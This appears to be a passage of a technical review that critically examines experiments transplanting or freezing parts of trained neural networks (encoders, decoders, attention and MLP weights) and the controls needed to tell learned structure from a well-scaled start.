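- With the trained encoder frozen and only the decoder rewound to an early checkpoint, further training of the decoder reached 97.6%, against 86.1% for training both halves from scratch.

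Probes could also detect from the encoder whether the number was odd or even by step 2,000, long before the answers were accurate. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concluded that the encoder learns the relevant arithmetic early and that the decoder is the main bottleneck.

There is a gap in this argument. The encoder that helped the new decoder came from the end of training, while the claim is about what the encoder contained near the beginning. A good final encoder is just as likely if the encoder improved slowly all along. (The 24,000 steps also leave out the steps that went into training the encoder in the first place, so this isn't a faster way to train a network.)

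The failed decoder transplant doesn't show where the knowledge is stored either. A new decoder can learn to find useful values wherever the encoder puts them, but a new encoder has to produce values in a form the frozen decoder's weights can handle, and its only training signal comes back through those weights. Training a new encoder would therefore be harder than training a new decoder even if the frozen decoder contained all the useful knowledge about the task.

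### Repeats with other training data

Gomezjurado Gonzalez repeated the experiments with two other random draws of training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 200,000 steps for the repeats, along with the two figures from the original comparison.

| Training data | New decoder, trained encoder | Rewound decoder, trained encoder | Both halves from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 97.6 | 86.1 |
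| Repeat 1 | 54.4 | 62.0 | 94.4 |
| Repeat 2 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 |

Of the three runs, the original had the best result for the rewound decoder and the worst for training from scratch. On average, training from scratch reached 92.3% and the rewound decoder 85.2%, the opposite of the headline result. New decoders learned quickly at the start in all three runs, so the early speed-up is more believable than the better final accuracy.

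Five more decoders, trained from different random starts on the same trained encoder, averaged 97.8%. The poor result in the first repeat was therefore probably due more to the change of training data than to an unlucky random start for the decoder. But in that comparison, training both halves jointly scored 96.9% rather than 86.1%, so the advantage of a frozen encoder shrank from 11.5 points to about one.

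### The random encoder

A revision from October 2026 adds the missing control by freezing an encoder at random values and training a new decoder on it, as was done with the trained encoder.

With 1,000 training integers, the decoder reaches 96% on the trained encoder and 27% on the random one, while training both halves from scratch gives 37%. The 69-point gap between the two encoders shows that the trained encoder contributes something it learned in training. The decoder can't learn the task from so few integers if the encoder only gives it scrambled digits.

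With 50,000 training integers, the random encoder does as well as the trained one, so a new decoder can learn the whole calculation without help from a trained encoder. The residual stream probably makes this possible. A random encoder adds arbitrary values to each digit's list of numbers but doesn't delete the digit, and a decoder with enough examples can learn to ignore the additions. The image classifiers from 2014 had no residual stream to carry the input past their random layers.

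In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiment, a new decoder's success on the trained encoder with the larger training set is not evidence that the encoder stores arithmetic, because with that much data a new decoder can also succeed without the trained encoder. The smaller set supports a narrower claim, that the trained encoder lets a new decoder learn from far fewer examples. The experiment doesn't show that the encoder could do the arithmetic without a decoder that trains on the task.

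Comparisons with a network trained from scratch should also count the examples used to train the encoder. If the encoder trained on one set of 1,000 integers and its new decoder on another, the pair has trained on up to 2,000 different integers, so a network trained from scratch on 1,000 is not a fair baseline.

### When the encoder becomes useful

In the revision, Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tests the timing directly by freezing encoders from different points in training and training a new decoder on each. The decoder trained on the encoder from step 2,000 scored 0.303, and the one trained on the encoder from step 500,000 scored 0.935. The encoder was evidently still learning things that a decoder needs long after it supposedly knew enough.

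The score at step 2,000 is not much above the 27% for a random encoder, though the two set-ups may differ. Parity (whether a number is odd or even) could already be read from the encoder at that step, but it can also be read from a random encoder.

An earlier version of the checkpoint test had suggested the opposite. New decoders trained on encoders from steps 2,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 all ended between 65% and 80%, with no clear improvement for the later encoders. Gomezjurado Gonzalez inferred that training the encoder beyond step 2,000 was a waste of effort. Even then, the results were well below the 97.8% that decoders reached on the fully trained encoder. The test also had no random encoder for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the 65% to 80% was due to the encoder.

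I'm cautious about the revised result because it comes from one seed. In the repeats above, changing only the training data moved one of the frozen-encoder results from 97.6% to 62.0%. The difference between 0.303 and 0.935 is probably too large to come from this kind of variation, but I wouldn't trust the exact shape of the curve between them.

### What the probes were reading

These probes succeed on a random encoder because they test whether a number's last digit can be recovered from the encoder's output, and a network can preserve a digit without having learned any arithmetic. In base 8, the last digit is the remainder after division by 8. For example, 83 is written 123 and leaves a remainder of 3. The last digit also determines parity and the remainder after division by 4.

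The remainder after division by 16 is slightly harder, because it also depends on whether the second-last digit is odd. In the original experiments, a probe for that digit's parity started at 0.676 accuracy and rose slowly to about 0.96 around step 130,000. The slow rise might reflect what the encoder was still learning, although the probe can't show that the decoder needed this information.

The study has a similar result for Pythia-1.4B, a pretrained language model with 1.4 billion weights. Before Pythia was trained on Collatz steps, a probe could read the last base-8 digit of the answer perfectly from its activations, although the model got every answer wrong. Gomezjurado Gonzalez originally took this to mean that fine-tuning only had to add a way to read out features the model already had.

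But finding the last digit of the answer takes little calculation. If the number is odd, its last digit determines the answer's last digit. If the number is even, there are two possibilities, and the parity of its second-last digit determines which is correct. A probe given only the number's last digit should therefore be right for every odd number and half the even ones, or 75% of the time. At the model's embedding layer, where each token's numbers contain nothing yet about its neighbours, the probe scored 0.755. The perfect score in later layers mostly shows that attention had brought in the neighbouring digit. The model still had to compute all the other digits of the answer.

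Removing information is a better test of whether the network uses it. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez deleted the direction that carried parity from the encoder's output, accuracy dropped by at most 8.2 points, at step 18,000, and by step 22,000 the drop was only 0.3 points. The network may have relied on this simple cue earlier in training, but the finished network hardly depended on that direction.

### What replaces the bottleneck

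The revision no longer attributes the delay mainly to a slow decoder. The long delay appears only when the training set has few distinct integers, and the number base determines how many are enough to avoid it.

The reason is in how carries work. To compute 3n + 1 by hand, go through the digits from the right. Multiply each digit by 3, add the incoming carry (which is 1 at the start, for the "+ 1"), write down what is left after division by the base, and carry the rest. In base 6, three times a digit is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15, and an incoming carry of at most 2 never pushes it past the next multiple of 6. So the outgoing carry depends only on the current digit. In base 8, three times 5 is 15, and an incoming carry of 1 is enough to turn it into 16. One changed digit can then affect all the digits to its left:

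| Number and next term | In base 8 | In base 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1363 → 4090 | 2523 → 7772 | 10151 → 30534 |
| 1365 → 4096 | 2525 → 10000 | 10153 → 30544 |

In base 8, changing the last digit of the input changes the whole answer, but in base 6 it changes only one digit. Halving is easier because in any even base, each digit of the result depends on just two neighbouring input digits.

In bases where the carries are this simple, transformers need several times fewer training integers. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted the order of the bases before training the models, and input length doesn't explain it. The same reasoning correctly predicts which bases are easy for a second Collatz-like rule, for integer division, across three model sizes, and for a decoder-only transformer. The decoder-only result counts against the original explanation, because a network without a separate encoder and decoder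 can't have difficulties caused by how the two divide the work.

The two accounts also differ on the training data. The original text describes drawing 1,000 numbers between 1 and 10,000 afresh at every training step, while the revision uses one fixed training set per run. If the original description is right, a model would have been trained on nearly every available number within about the first hundred steps, and "1,000 training examples" would have been the size of a batch. But the same text also describes a base-2 model memorising "its 1,000 training examples", which only makes sense for a fixed set. This ambiguity makes the older percentages hard to compare with the newer ones, because the number of different integers in the training data determines whether there is a long delay at all.

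It is not known how far these results extend beyond arithmetic. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had already cautioned that the evidence comes from small, controlled tasks, that the split between encoder and decoder makes the experiments unusually clean, and that larger pretrained models might behave differently. The random-encoder result is useful even if it doesn't generalise, because it shows that a new partner can succeed on a frozen module that doesn't contain the skill, and that possibility makes the control worth running.

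### Moving the encoder to another base or task

Two other transplants in the same study look different once a random encoder is on the table.

In one of them, Gomezjurado Gonzalez took an encoder that had learned the task in base 24, where it is easy, and trained a new decoder on it in base 2, where it is hard. These networks averaged 75.1% over six seeds, against 36.5% for base-2 networks trained from scratch. On odd numbers, the averages were 52.4% and 11.9%. The networks with the transplanted encoder did better on every seed, so the transplant almost certainly helps.

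It is less clear why freezing a trained encoder helps. Part of the gain may come from keeping the encoder fixed, rather than from what it has learned, because base-2 networks can be unstable. In a separate run, one reached 56% at step 16,000 and then collapsed permanently to zero as the variation in its encoder's output shrank from about five dimensions to one. A frozen encoder can't collapse like this, whatever it contains. None of the six networks that started from scratch ended at zero, but one finished at 11.7%. Testing a frozen random encoder in base 2 would separate the effect of keeping the encoder fixed from the effect of what it has learned.

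The other transplant pairs a frozen encoder with a new decoder for a different task. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze a Collatz encoder and trained a new decoder to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The pair reached 63.2%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained from scratch. In the opposite direction, a new Collatz decoder on a frozen divisor encoder got stuck at 9.5%, compared with 86% or more from scratch. Gomezjurado Gonzalez takes this asymmetry as evidence that Collatz training produces broadly useful features and divisor training doesn't.

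The 63.2% is only slightly higher than a decoder would score by ignoring its input and always answering "1". The two numbers were random, and the probability that two random whole numbers have no common factor is 6/π², or about 61%. The Collatz encoder allowed roughly 2 of the 12 points that a network can gain over that baseline by learning something about the task.

The failure in the other direction is more informative. The divisor encoder scored 9.5%, worse than the random encoder in the test with 1,000 integers, though the training conditions differed. If a matched comparison gave the same order, it would mean that training on one task can make a module a worse starting point than an untrained one, by removing details that another task needs and a random network would keep.

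### Transplanting only an embedding

In a grokking network, one can also transplant a part much smaller than an encoder, such as the embedding, which is the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) proposes GrokTransfer, which takes this table from a small network and uses it to initialize a larger one.

The procedure has two steps. First, train a small, weak model on the task and keep its embedding table E_W, which has one row for each of the d_v tokens and d_W numbers in each row. The large target model needs d_T numbers per token, so its embedding becomes a product of two tables:

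E_T = A · B

A starts as a copy of E_W, and B starts as a random table with d_W rows and d_T columns. Training then updates the whole target model, including A and B.

If there are 100 tokens, and the weak model uses 4 numbers per token while the target uses 128, A has 400 entries and B has 512. The resulting table has 12,800 entries, but its rows can vary in only four directions. B connects the two models, so the weak model can have a different width from the target or even a different architecture. For example, the method can pass an embedding from a simple fully connected network to a transformer.

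The idea is that grokking is slow because the network first memorises its examples and only later finds a representation that suits the task. A network that starts with an informative embedding may skip the memorisation stage. The weak model doesn't have to solve the task perfectly, which is an advantage over methods that need a fully generalising model to speed up another's training.

Since A keeps training, this is a case of selective transfer, and a speed-up would show only that the embedding is a better starting point. Even that conclusion requires a comparison with a random A of the same shape. The product A · B restricts the target's embedding to a few directions, which might make memorising harder regardless of what A contains, and a random A would impose the same restriction without the weak model's knowledge. With the Collatz encoder, by contrast, the encoder was frozen while a decoder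 trained on it, so the result depended more on what the encoder already contained and less on what it could become.

### Either half of a speech recogniser

Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, froze halves of much larger networks to find out which half has to change for a model to learn languages with little training data. The networks were pretrained speech recognisers, and the 50 languages tested had 82 hours of training audio in all. The scores below are character error rates, roughly the share of characters a model gets wrong, averaged over the languages.

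Qwen3-ASR 0.6B has an audio encoder followed by a decoder, a language model that writes the text. Before any training, and with the name of the language in its prompt, its error was 51.5%. Training the whole network reduced the error to 18.2%. Training with the encoder frozen reduced it to 21.0%, and training with the decoder frozen reduced it to 19.6%. Training either half alone therefore achieved most of the improvement from full training, 92% with the encoder frozen and 96% with the decoder frozen. Whisper small, a model from another family, showed the same pattern.

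Each half can make up for the other, and the two shares add up to far more than 100%. They therefore don't show where the learning goes when both halves train. We can't conclude from the first figure that the new languages end up in the decoder, or from the second that they end up in the encoder.

The frozen decoder did slightly better here, but a frozen decoder did very badly in the Collatz study because it was paired with a different kind of encoder. Gomezjurado Gonzalez gave the decoder a new, randomly initialized encoder, which had to learn to produce output the decoder could use. Zolkepli kept the encoder that the decoder had trained with, so the two already fit together and needed only adjustment.

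Two other models failed when their encoders were frozen. w2v-BERT 2.0 comes without a decoder, so it gets a new output layer that has to pick a character for each short stretch of audio directly from the encoder's activations. With the encoder frozen, the error remained at 77.6%, while training the encoder as well reduced it to 14.6% within five epochs. In Parakeet, whose decoder sees the audio only one short frame at a time, the error with a frozen encoder was 53.5%, hardly better than the 55.7% before training.

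Zolkepli's explanation is that Qwen and Whisper have decoders that can attend to the whole recording and combine the information they need, while a simple output layer can't. If so, the 77.6% doesn't show that w2v-BERT's encoder lacks useful information about these languages, because a more powerful partner might extract much more. A failed linear probe has the same problem, since a new linear output layer on a frozen encoder is more or less a probe.

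The study also has a control in which the whole model starts from random weights. These networks had the same architecture and data but no pretraining, and they ended 60 to 77 points behind. Their training settings were not fully tuned, but that is unlikely to account for much of the gap, so nearly all of the final performance depends on pretraining. The control doesn't show which half the benefit comes from, because both halves were random. To test Zolkepli's claim that an encoder never trained on these languages already provides most of what the decoder needs, one would also want to train a pretrained decoder with a frozen random encoder. I'd expect it to fail badly, given how much harder audio is than a few digits, but the Collatz result is a reason not to assume so.

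Freezing individual parts of a larger model made less difference. In Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B, freezing the audio encoder raised the error by 0.8 points, and training only the audio side left it 3.1 points higher. Most of this model's weights are in its "experts", a set of alternative MLPs from which the model uses only a few for each token. Freezing 29.4 billion expert weights, out of 32.2 billion trainable weights, raised the error by only 0.1 points.

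Zolkepli then repeated the comparison with a learning rate that fell to zero over the two epochs instead of staying constant. This time, freezing the experts made the result 0.8 points worse, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.1. The model, the data and the frozen weights were the same in both comparisons, so the effect of freezing the experts depended on the training schedule, and the first result does not show that they have no part in learning a new language.

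## Starting a new network from selected trained parts

In selective transfer, researchers pretrain a network, keep only its attention weights or only its MLP weights, and set the other weights to new random values. They then train the whole network on a new task and compare it with one that started with entirely random weights. Unlike the weights of a frozen module, the transferred weights can change during training, so the new parts don't have to do all the adapting.

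Because training updates all the weights, a good result supports saying that knowledge is "located" in the module only in the loosest sense, which is that the module is a better starting point than random weights for learning this particular task. Even that claim needs further controls, because pretrained weights can help just by having a convenient scale.

### Adding a part and taking one away

Researchers can add one pretrained component to a randomly initialized network and measure the gain, which tests whether that component alone is enough to give a head start. They can also start with the full pretrained network, reset one component and measure how much of the head start disappears, which tests whether the head start depends on that component when the others are in place.

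In a network made only of attention and MLPs, both tests would use the same hybrids. Pretrained attention with random MLPs is a random network with attention added, but it is also a pretrained network with its MLPs reset. Only the comparison changes. If S is the score after training on the new task:

gain from adding attention = S(attention only) − S(random)

loss from resetting attention = S(full) − S(MLPs only)

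The loss minus the gain is the interaction:

interaction = S(full) − S(attention only) − S(MLPs only) + S(random)

If the interaction is zero, the two tests agree about how much attention matters. In practice they can disagree completely.

### Procedural pretraining

In procedural pretraining, a language model first trains on sequences that a short program can generate, such as balanced brackets. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so whatever carries over to another task must be more general than factual knowledge.

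*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on very small transformers, with two layers, four attention heads and 16 numbers per token. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a longer version published at the ICML conference, used more donors and larger models.

Each donor learned one kind of sequence. "Identity" donors copied a row of symbols, "Set" donors removed repeated symbols, and "Dyck" donors predicted nested brackets. Others reversed a row, deleted a symbol, or predicted the next state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step.

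The recipients then trained for 10,000 steps on a new task, with ten random seeds per combination. In the recall task, called Haystack, the model reads 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and has to give the value paired with it. The other tasks were two forms of addition and sorting ten numbers.

If E stands for the embeddings, A for attention and F for the MLPs, the starting points were:

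full transfer = (E pretrained, A pretrained, F pretrained)

attention only = (E random, A pretrained, F random)

MLPs only = (E random, A random, F pretrained)

The table shows mean accuracy on Haystack, in per cent, for two donors.

| Starting weights | Identity donor | Dyck donor, 4 bracket types |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Attention only | 99.0 | 11.6 |
| MLPs only | 7.0 | 8.7 |
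| Full transfer | 18.8 | 98.3 |

With the Identity donor, transferring attention alone beat full transfer by 80 points. With the Dyck donor, only full transfer worked. Adding the Dyck donor's attention to a random network gained 0.3 points, while removing it from the full transfer, leaving only the MLPs, lost 89.6. Both comparisons are needed to see that this attention helped only in combination with the transferred MLPs.

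The longer study tried nine donors on Haystack. For five of them, attention alone brought accuracy to between 89% and 99%. MLPs alone never did better than a random start. This makes sense because the task is to move a value from one position to another, which MLPs can't do.

The exception was reversed addition, in which the model adds two ten-digit numbers written with the lowest digit first, so it can work out the carries in the order it writes. Jiang and colleagues report that MLP-only and full transfer did better than attention-only transfer. However, the MLP-only averages ranged from 55.2% to 75.8%, all below the 76.4% average from a random start. The pretrained MLPs mostly did less damage than the pretrained attention, but on average they did not improve on a random start. Results also varied by more than 20 points between seeds. Only full transfer from the automaton donor and some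 of the bracket donors averaged more than the random start, with a best average of 91.1%.

The team also built a recipient from two donors, with attention from Set and MLPs from the automaton. On reversed addition, this combination reached 82.9%, compared with 54.4% for the Set attention alone and 70.5% for the automaton MLPs alone. Its average over four tasks was 89.3%, compared with 80.6% for the Set attention alone and 57.4% for a random start. The two parts had never been trained together, so pretrained modules can work well as a starting point even when they haven't adapted to each other.

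### How a part can do better than the whole

Suppose a donor learns to repeat a row of digits with 1 added to each, so that 3 5 7 becomes 4 6 8. Its attention fetches the right digit and its MLPs add the 1. Which part is useful depends on what the recipient has to learn:

| New task | Answer to 3 5 7 | Useful part of the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the digits | 3 5 7 | Attention |
| Reverse the digits and add 1 to each | 8 6 4 | MLPs |
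| Repeat the digits and add 1 to each | 4 6 8 | Both |

When the task is simply to repeat the digits, a network built from the donor's attention and small random MLPs starts out close to the right answer. The full donor gets every digit wrong and has to unlearn addition first. The same donor's attention hinders the new network when the task is to reverse the digits.

Shinnick and colleagues explain their 80-point gap in much the same way, saying that the attention had learned something general while the MLPs had learned mechanisms specific to the old task. This explanation can't be complete, because neither part did much harm alone on sorting. A network reached 82.7% from a random start, 91.3% with only the Identity donor's attention, and 74.5% with only its MLPs, but 19.9% with full transfer. Something about the complete set must have caused that drop.

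The embeddings may account for some of the 80-point difference. Full transfer gave every token the same starting vector, the average of the donor's token vectors, because the old and new vocabularies didn't match. The partial transfers gave each token its own random vector. Identical starting vectors don't prevent learning, since the Dyck donor reached 98.3% on Haystack with them. Nobody reports a test that combines attention and MLPs from one donor with random embeddings.

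The embeddings could also explain why the Dyck donor needed full transfer. The donor's E includes position embeddings, which encode each token's place in the sequence, and the partial transfers discarded them. Dyck sequences had 128 tokens, so these embeddings cover all 61 positions in a Haystack problem. The Dyck attention may have depended on them rather than on the MLPs.

*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemistry models, provides better evidence for overspecialised MLPs. The recipient, a 12-layer transformer, learned to predict lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat) from about 4,000 labelled molecules written as text. The researchers kept the token embeddings at random values throughout procedural pretraining and never transferred them, so none of the benefit could come from them.

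Friedemann and colleagues also varied how long the donor trained. With 128 types of bracket, a donor trained for 500 steps reduced the recipient's error by 7.7% compared with a random start. A donor trained for 24,000 steps, which performed its bracket task almost perfectly, increased the error by 13.3%. When they transferred only the attention weights, bracket donors still helped after even the longest training. For donors that reversed sequences or found shortest paths in a graph, the benefit shrank more slowly than with full transfer but eventually disappeared. Some of the harm from long pretraining therefore seems to build up outside attention. It is probably in the MLPs, though attention-only transfer also left out the normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers entering each layer.

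With moderate pretraining, transferring only attention matched or beat full transfer for nested brackets, crossing brackets and reversal. Transferring only the MLPs lost most of the benefit. For the shortest-path donor, both attention and the MLPs had to be transferred. The nested-bracket result differs from the one on Haystack. One reason may be that this model computes position inside the attention layers, so transferring attention alone doesn't leave behind a separate table of position embeddings.

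### Code and natural language

Jiang and colleagues also trained 12-layer models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on real text and code. The donors had learned to remove repeats, sort a row or merge two rows. This time, every recipient started with random token embeddings, even those with full transfer, which makes the comparison cleaner.

Attention-only transfer worked best on Java code without comments, while MLP-only transfer worked best on English text from Wikipedia and the web collection C4. Full transfer was best overall for documented code and math word problems, both of which mix language with formal structure.

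On C4, full transfer from a donor trained on 2.1 million procedural tokens let the recipient match ordinary training with 55% of the text. When only the MLPs were transferred, it needed 42%. So transferring some modules can work better than transferring all of them even without the difference in embeddings, though by much less than 80 points.

The MLPs' success on English is surprising because many researchers think MLPs store a language model's facts, and these were trained on sorted rows of symbols, which contain no facts about the world. The MLPs must have contributed something other than world knowledge.

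The recipient's task may not be the only reason one part worked better than another, because the donors for Java and Wikipedia also differed in learning rate. The team had matched each donor's learning rate to its recipient's. C4 and the documented code are a fairer comparison because they shared a learning rate. They differed in weight decay, but MLPs still worked better on C4 when the team repeated that experiment with the weight decay used for code. The difference between the C4 and documented-code results therefore probably comes from what the recipient had to learn.

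Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about web text in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. They pretrained models on grids of 12 by 12 cells that change over time. A small random neural network sets the update rule for each sequence, and the model has to work out the rule from earlier grids. The main experiments used a model with 1.6 billion weights and 164 million tokens of this data.

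Lee and colleagues used the resetting design. Resetting attention hurt performance the most on both web text and documented code. Keeping the pretrained MLPs and normalisation made the model worse on web text but made little difference on code.

The choice between adding and resetting doesn't explain the conflict, because an MLP-only start is close to a full transfer with attention reset. On C4, the MLP-only start beat full transfer, but on Lee and colleagues' web text, resetting attention was the worst choice. The studies differ in donor data, model size and the length of pretraining. The larger model's MLPs may have become overspecialised, as the long-trained bracket donors did in the chemistry study, because the model was trained on 164 million tokens, roughly 80 times the 2.1 million that sufficed on C4. Nobody has tested this directly, but someone could train one automaton donor, save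 checkpoints, and repeat the attention-only and MLP-only transfers from each.

### Attention that needs its neighbours

In self-pretraining, the donor and recipient use the same data. The model first learns to fill in hidden parts of its inputs and then trains on the labels. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) studied image tasks in which the model reads a picture as one long row of pixels. In CIFAR-10, the model classifies what the picture shows, and in PathFinder, it determines whether a line connects two points.

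The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds. The embedding layer here turns each pixel into a list of numbers.

| Pretrained parts kept | CIFAR-10 | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 53.2 | 68.6 |
| Attention and normalisation | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Attention and embeddings | 57.8 | 70.9 |
| Attention, normalisation and embeddings | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| MLPs, normalisation and embeddings | 49.5 | 66.9 |
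| Everything | 72.1 | 85.0 |

On CIFAR-10, copying only the pretrained attention weights into a new network recovers about 3 of the 22 points gained by full self-pretraining. Copying the normalisation and embeddings as well raises this to 21. Adding those two parts to pretrained MLPs gives no improvement, so the benefit depends mainly on combining them with pretrained attention. On PathFinder, pretrained MLPs don't help without pretrained attention, but they add 7 points when all the other pretrained parts are included.

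Coser and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the transplanted attention weights and their new inputs. An attention layer compares tokens by multiplying their vectors by its query and key weights, so its pattern depends on both its inputs and its weights. New embeddings or normalisation change the scale and distribution of those inputs. The first layer then mixes the wrong tokens, which gives the next layer inputs that differ even more from those it was trained on.

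The experiments used one-layer models, where errors can't accumulate across layers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.6% from a random start and 60.3% with full transfer. Transferring only the query and key weights gave 60.7%, and transferring everything else gave 50.2%. The query and key weights alone produced the whole gain, and resetting them removed most of it. Because the two tests agree, this is the clearest localisation of a head start among these studies.

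The pretrained query and key weights had learned to make each token attend mostly to its neighbours. Training on labels has trouble producing this pattern. Suppose three tokens have values 3, 6 and 9, and a classifier uses only the average of the attention layer's outputs. If every token attends equally to all three, the outputs are 6, 6 and 6. If every token attends only to itself, they are 3, 6 and 9. The average is 6 in both cases, so training on the label doesn't favour either pattern. A task that involves predicting each hidden value separately can distinguish them. Coser and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model. Real networks put MLPs between attention and the average, so the limitation may not fully apply to them.

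Fixing attention at random values while training the rest of the network from scratch slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 50.3% to 53.5%, and made no difference on three of the other four tasks. Training on labels evidently made little use of attention. Selective transfer may therefore favour a component because training on the new task does little to improve it, even if the donor learned just as much in other components. Transferring a component that the recipient can learn quickly from scratch will show little benefit, however much useful knowledge the component holds.

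### MLPs for an image model, attention for BERT

One transfer method gave opposite results for two kinds of model. In *Breaking the Scale Barrier*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) start small networks from larger ones using a method called FRONT, which treats the donor's weights rather like an image to compress. It separates smooth patterns across layers and units from fine detail, then converts only the smooth patterns into weights for a network of another size.

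DeiT, a transformer that classifies images, was shrunk from 12 layers to 4. After ten epochs of training, transferring all modules gave 55.3% accuracy on ImageNet, transferring only the MLPs gave 54.8%, and starting from random weights gave 34.7%. Transferring the MLPs alone therefore produced 20.1 of the 20.6 points gained by transferring everything.

They also shrank BERT, a text encoder, from 12 layers to 6 and averaged its scores on seven language tasks:

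| Modules transferred to the smaller BERT | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.31 |
| MLPs | 58.08 |
| Normalisation | 59.17 |
| Attention | 63.61 |
| All | 64.63 |

Attention alone supplied 91% of the gain, normalisation alone 52% and the MLPs alone 42%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, as they did for the two halves of the speech recogniser. Normalisation did better than the MLPs even though it has only a tiny fraction of their weights. Nearly half the average gain came from a single task, judging how similar two sentences are, but the modules rank in the same order without it.

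Shen and colleagues interpret the contrast as a difference between vision and language, but the experiments also differed in how closely the donor's task matched the recipient's. The DeiT donor had already learned the recipient's task, classifying ImageNet photographs, while the BERT donor had learned to fill in missing words and its recipient had to judge sentences. Self-pretraining is a counterexample to the general claim, since attention was the important part in those image tasks.

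Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, changed the recipient's attention calculation instead of its task. They copied weights from standard image transformers into "linear" ones, whose attention formula takes less computation. The query, key and value weights still fit, but the new formula uses them differently.

Copying attention alone barely helped. On ImageNet, the team tried five donor networks with different pretraining methods and four kinds of linear attention, and the results ranged from 1.6 points below a random start to 0.8 above it. On six smaller datasets, most of the benefit came from copying the MLPs.

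Qin and colleagues conclude that attention weights are specific to the attention formula, while MLP weights are not. But their donors include DeiT, and FRONT found that nearly all the benefit from DeiT came from its MLPs even when the recipient kept the standard formula. The change of formula may therefore explain less of the attention weights' failure than it seems to.

### Does the answer belong to the donor?

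| Study | Donor learned | Recipient learned | Best part to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Copying a row | Recall (Haystack) | Attention |
| Jiang and colleagues | Nested brackets | Recall (Haystack) | Everything |
| Jiang and colleagues | Cellular automaton | Reversed addition | Everything |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sorting, merging or removing repeats | Java code | Attention |
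| Jiang and colleagues | Sorting, merging or removing repeats | English text | MLPs |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sorting, merging or removing repeats | Documented code, mathematics | Everything |
| Lee and colleagues | Neural cellular automata | Web text | Attention; keeping MLPs hurts |
| Lee and colleagues | Neural cellular automata | Documented code | Attention; MLPs hardly matter |
| Coser and colleagues | Hidden pixels | Labels for the same images | Attention with normalisation and embeddings |
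| Friedemann and colleagues | Brackets or reversal | Lipophilicity | Attention |
| Friedemann and colleagues | Shortest paths | Lipophilicity | Everything |
| Friedemann and colleagues | Neural cellular automata | Lipophilicity | No clear benefit |
| Shen and colleagues | ImageNet labels | ImageNet labels, smaller model | MLPs |
| Shen and colleagues | Missing words | Language tasks, smaller model | Attention |
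| Qin and colleagues | Photographs | Image labels, linear attention | MLPs |

The same kind of donor gives different results for different recipients, so the useful knowledge does not simply sit in one part of the donor. With donors that learned to sort, merge or remove repeats, attention was the better part to transplant for Java, and MLPs were better for English. Neural cellular automata donors helped with web text but had no clear effect on lipophilicity.

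Which trained parts to transplant depends on the combination of donor and recipient, not on the recipient's task alone. Haystack recipients did best with only the attention weights from a copying donor, but needed all the weights from a bracket donor. Lipophilicity recipients needed only attention from a reversal donor, but both parts from a shortest-path donor. The choice also depends on the architecture, how long the donor trained, and which neighbouring weights were transplanted with them.

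In the table, transplanted attention outperforms transplanted MLPs more often than the reverse, especially when the donor was trained on abstract sequences. That makes attention a reasonable first guess for a new experiment of this kind. The pattern is weaker evidence about transformers in general, because several of the studies chose similar donor tasks and some share authors.

A losing component may still contain useful knowledge. When Qin and colleagues trained the linear attention layers to imitate the outputs of the original attention, most recipients recovered much of the accuracy that copying the weights had not restored. The original attention computed something the recipients could use, but its weights didn't produce it under the linear attention formula.

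## Controls that separate learned structure from a well-scaled start

Pretrained weights can help a new network just by being well scaled. If every layer of a plain 20-layer network halves the signal it receives, only about a millionth of the signal reaches the output, which makes the network hard to train. A module from a trained network may have better-scaled weights as well as learned structure, and comparing it with an ordinary random start can't separate the two effects.

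### Damaging a module on purpose

To separate the effect of learned structure from that of well-scaled weights, researchers damage the donor's module in a way that removes what it learned but keeps the size of its weights, then repeat the transfer. They can shuffle the weights within each layer, replace each weight with a random number from a distribution with the same mean and variance, or add random noise to every weight. A fourth control instead trains the donor on damaged data, for example by shuffling the symbols in each training sequence.

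Take a layer with weights [[2,0],[0,2]], which passes on both of its inputs, doubled. Its four weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With inputs of 3 and 5:

| Version of the layer | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | [[2,0],[0,2]] | 6 and 10 |
| Shuffled | [[0,0],[2,2]] | 0 and 16 |
| Redrawn with the same mean and variance | [[0.4,2.3],[1.1,−0.2]] | 12.7 and 2.3 |
| Noise of about 0.1 added | [[2.1,−0.1],[0.1,1.9]] | 5.8 and 9.8 |

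This shuffle keeps every value in the layer but leaves only the sum of the two inputs. The redrawn layer mixes the inputs but preserves the information in both, so later layers could learn to separate them. Weak noise barely changes the outputs, so researchers test several strengths.

The results are easiest to compare as a share of the donor's benefit. If S is the score after further training:

share kept = (S(control) − S(random)) / (S(intact) − S(random))

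A share near 1 means the size and spread of the weights are enough to explain the benefit, while a share near 0 means their arrangement mattered.

### Medical images

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) used the redrawing control in *Transfusion* to study the common practice in medical imaging of starting from a network trained on ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina and measured how often it ranked a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. With all of the roughly 250,000 training images, pretraining on ImageNet raised this rate only from 96.4% to 96.7%, but it made learning faster.

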